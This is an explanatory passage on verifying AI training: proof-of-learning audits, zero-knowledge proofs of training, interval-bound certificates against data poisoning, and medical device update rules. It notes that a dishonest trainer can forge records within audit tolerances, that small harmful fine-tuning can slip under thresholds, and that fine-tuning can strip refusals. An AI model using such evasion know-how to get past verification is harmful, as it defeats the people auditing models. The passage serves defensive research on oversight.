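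Proof-of-learning is a method for checking where the weights came from. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves checkpoints during the run and records the data and settings used between them. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and measures the distance between the result and the next checkpoint. The distance is rarely zero, because small differences in how chips round numbers make repeated runs diverge, so the auditor accepts any distance below a tolerance. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance should be above this rounding noise but far below the typical distance between separate runs.

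A dishonest trainer can try to construct a false record whose errors stay within the tolerance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes work that found systemic vulnerabilities in this kind of proof, and lists making it robust as an open problem. A harmful change can also be very small. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ten steps of harmful fine-tuning moved a Qwen model with 7 billion weights by only 0.071, so such a change could go unnoticed if the tolerance were larger than that.

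Repeating an entire training run to check it would take as much computation as the original, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, and the trainer may not want to reveal the data or weights. With zero-knowledge proofs, a trainer can prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. For now, these proofs are practical mainly for small models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a system that proves one training update in under a second for a network with 10 million weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes proofs of training as early prototypes.

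*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving the result of training instead of its history. The trainer commits to the weights so that they can't change. The auditor then picks test sequences, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. The trainer must commit before seeing the test for the same reason that a developer must fix a box before drawing the final test cases. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the covered operations took 131 seconds. The proof shows one model's score on the chosen sequences, but not what data produced the model.

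Even a perfect record of the data would not establish safety, since fine-tuning on harmless conversations can remove a model's refusals.

### Weights that a run could have reached

For the second certificate, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, follow a box of weights through training. The box starts as a single point, because the starting weights are known. At each step, the program bounds all the updates that could occur if an attacker had changed up to n examples in the current batch and had also tampered with earlier batches. It then expands the box to include every possible result. For the learning rate α and an update between Δ_low and Δ_high, the new limits are

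θ_low − αΔ_high and θ_high − αΔ_low.

Suppose a network has one weight w, which starts at 0 and learns to match the average label in each batch. All ten labels in a batch are 1, but an attacker can change one of them to 0, so the average m is between 0.9 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step changes w to w − 0.5(w − m), which is halfway between w and m. However long training lasts, the reachable values never span more than 0.1. But w appears twice in the formula, and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated:

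| Training steps | True width of the reachable interval | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 5.7 |

The slack therefore builds up over training steps as well as layers. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) measured this slack on a model with ten weights and 128 training examples, where an attacker could flip one label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds and gave limits with a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation of each weight's limits took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3, so the interval method's limits were about 22 times too wide. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp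 and colleagues, 2026) treated the attack, the training and the final test as one exact problem. This problem could be solved only for single linear layers with 80 to 320 training examples. On one of these datasets, the program found the exact answer within an hour only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. The faster methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on these small datasets.

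The interval method can still give useful results when training changes only part of a network. In the 2024 experiments, the team fine-tuned the dense layer of a small network that detects disease in retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 images, half of them showing a disease new to the network. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's original accuracy until about 600 of these 3,000 images could have wrong labels. The team also certified fine-tuning of the dense layers in a network that steers a car.

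These experiments also include the third certificate, for accuracy. Once the program has a box of reachable weights, it runs interval bound propagation on the test cases and counts those that every network in the box gets right. One could instead compute a safe box beforehand with Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' method and check that it contains the reachable box. The reachable box can only err by being too large, and the safe box by being too small, so this check can reject a safe run but won't approve an unsafe one, barring sampling error in the safe box.

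A reachable box applies to a single training run with known starting weights, a known data order and a stated limit on the attacker. A safe box covers any later update that keeps the weights inside it. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can enforce this limit itself. If it publishes the weights, users can train them to values outside the box, but anyone who has the new weights can check whether they are still inside.

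### Planned updates to medical software

Medical regulators already have a process in which proofs about future updates could be used. In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published guidelines on "predetermined change control plans", which describe planned updates to medical devices that use machine learning.

A certified box would suit regulators who want evidence of safety in advance, because it covers updates that nobody has made yet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such certificates as evidence, but they don't report any regulator accepting one. A certificate can guarantee that a scanner's software will remain accurate on the kinds of patients in the original test, but not that an update for a new group of patients will work for them, so the maker would need other evidence for that.
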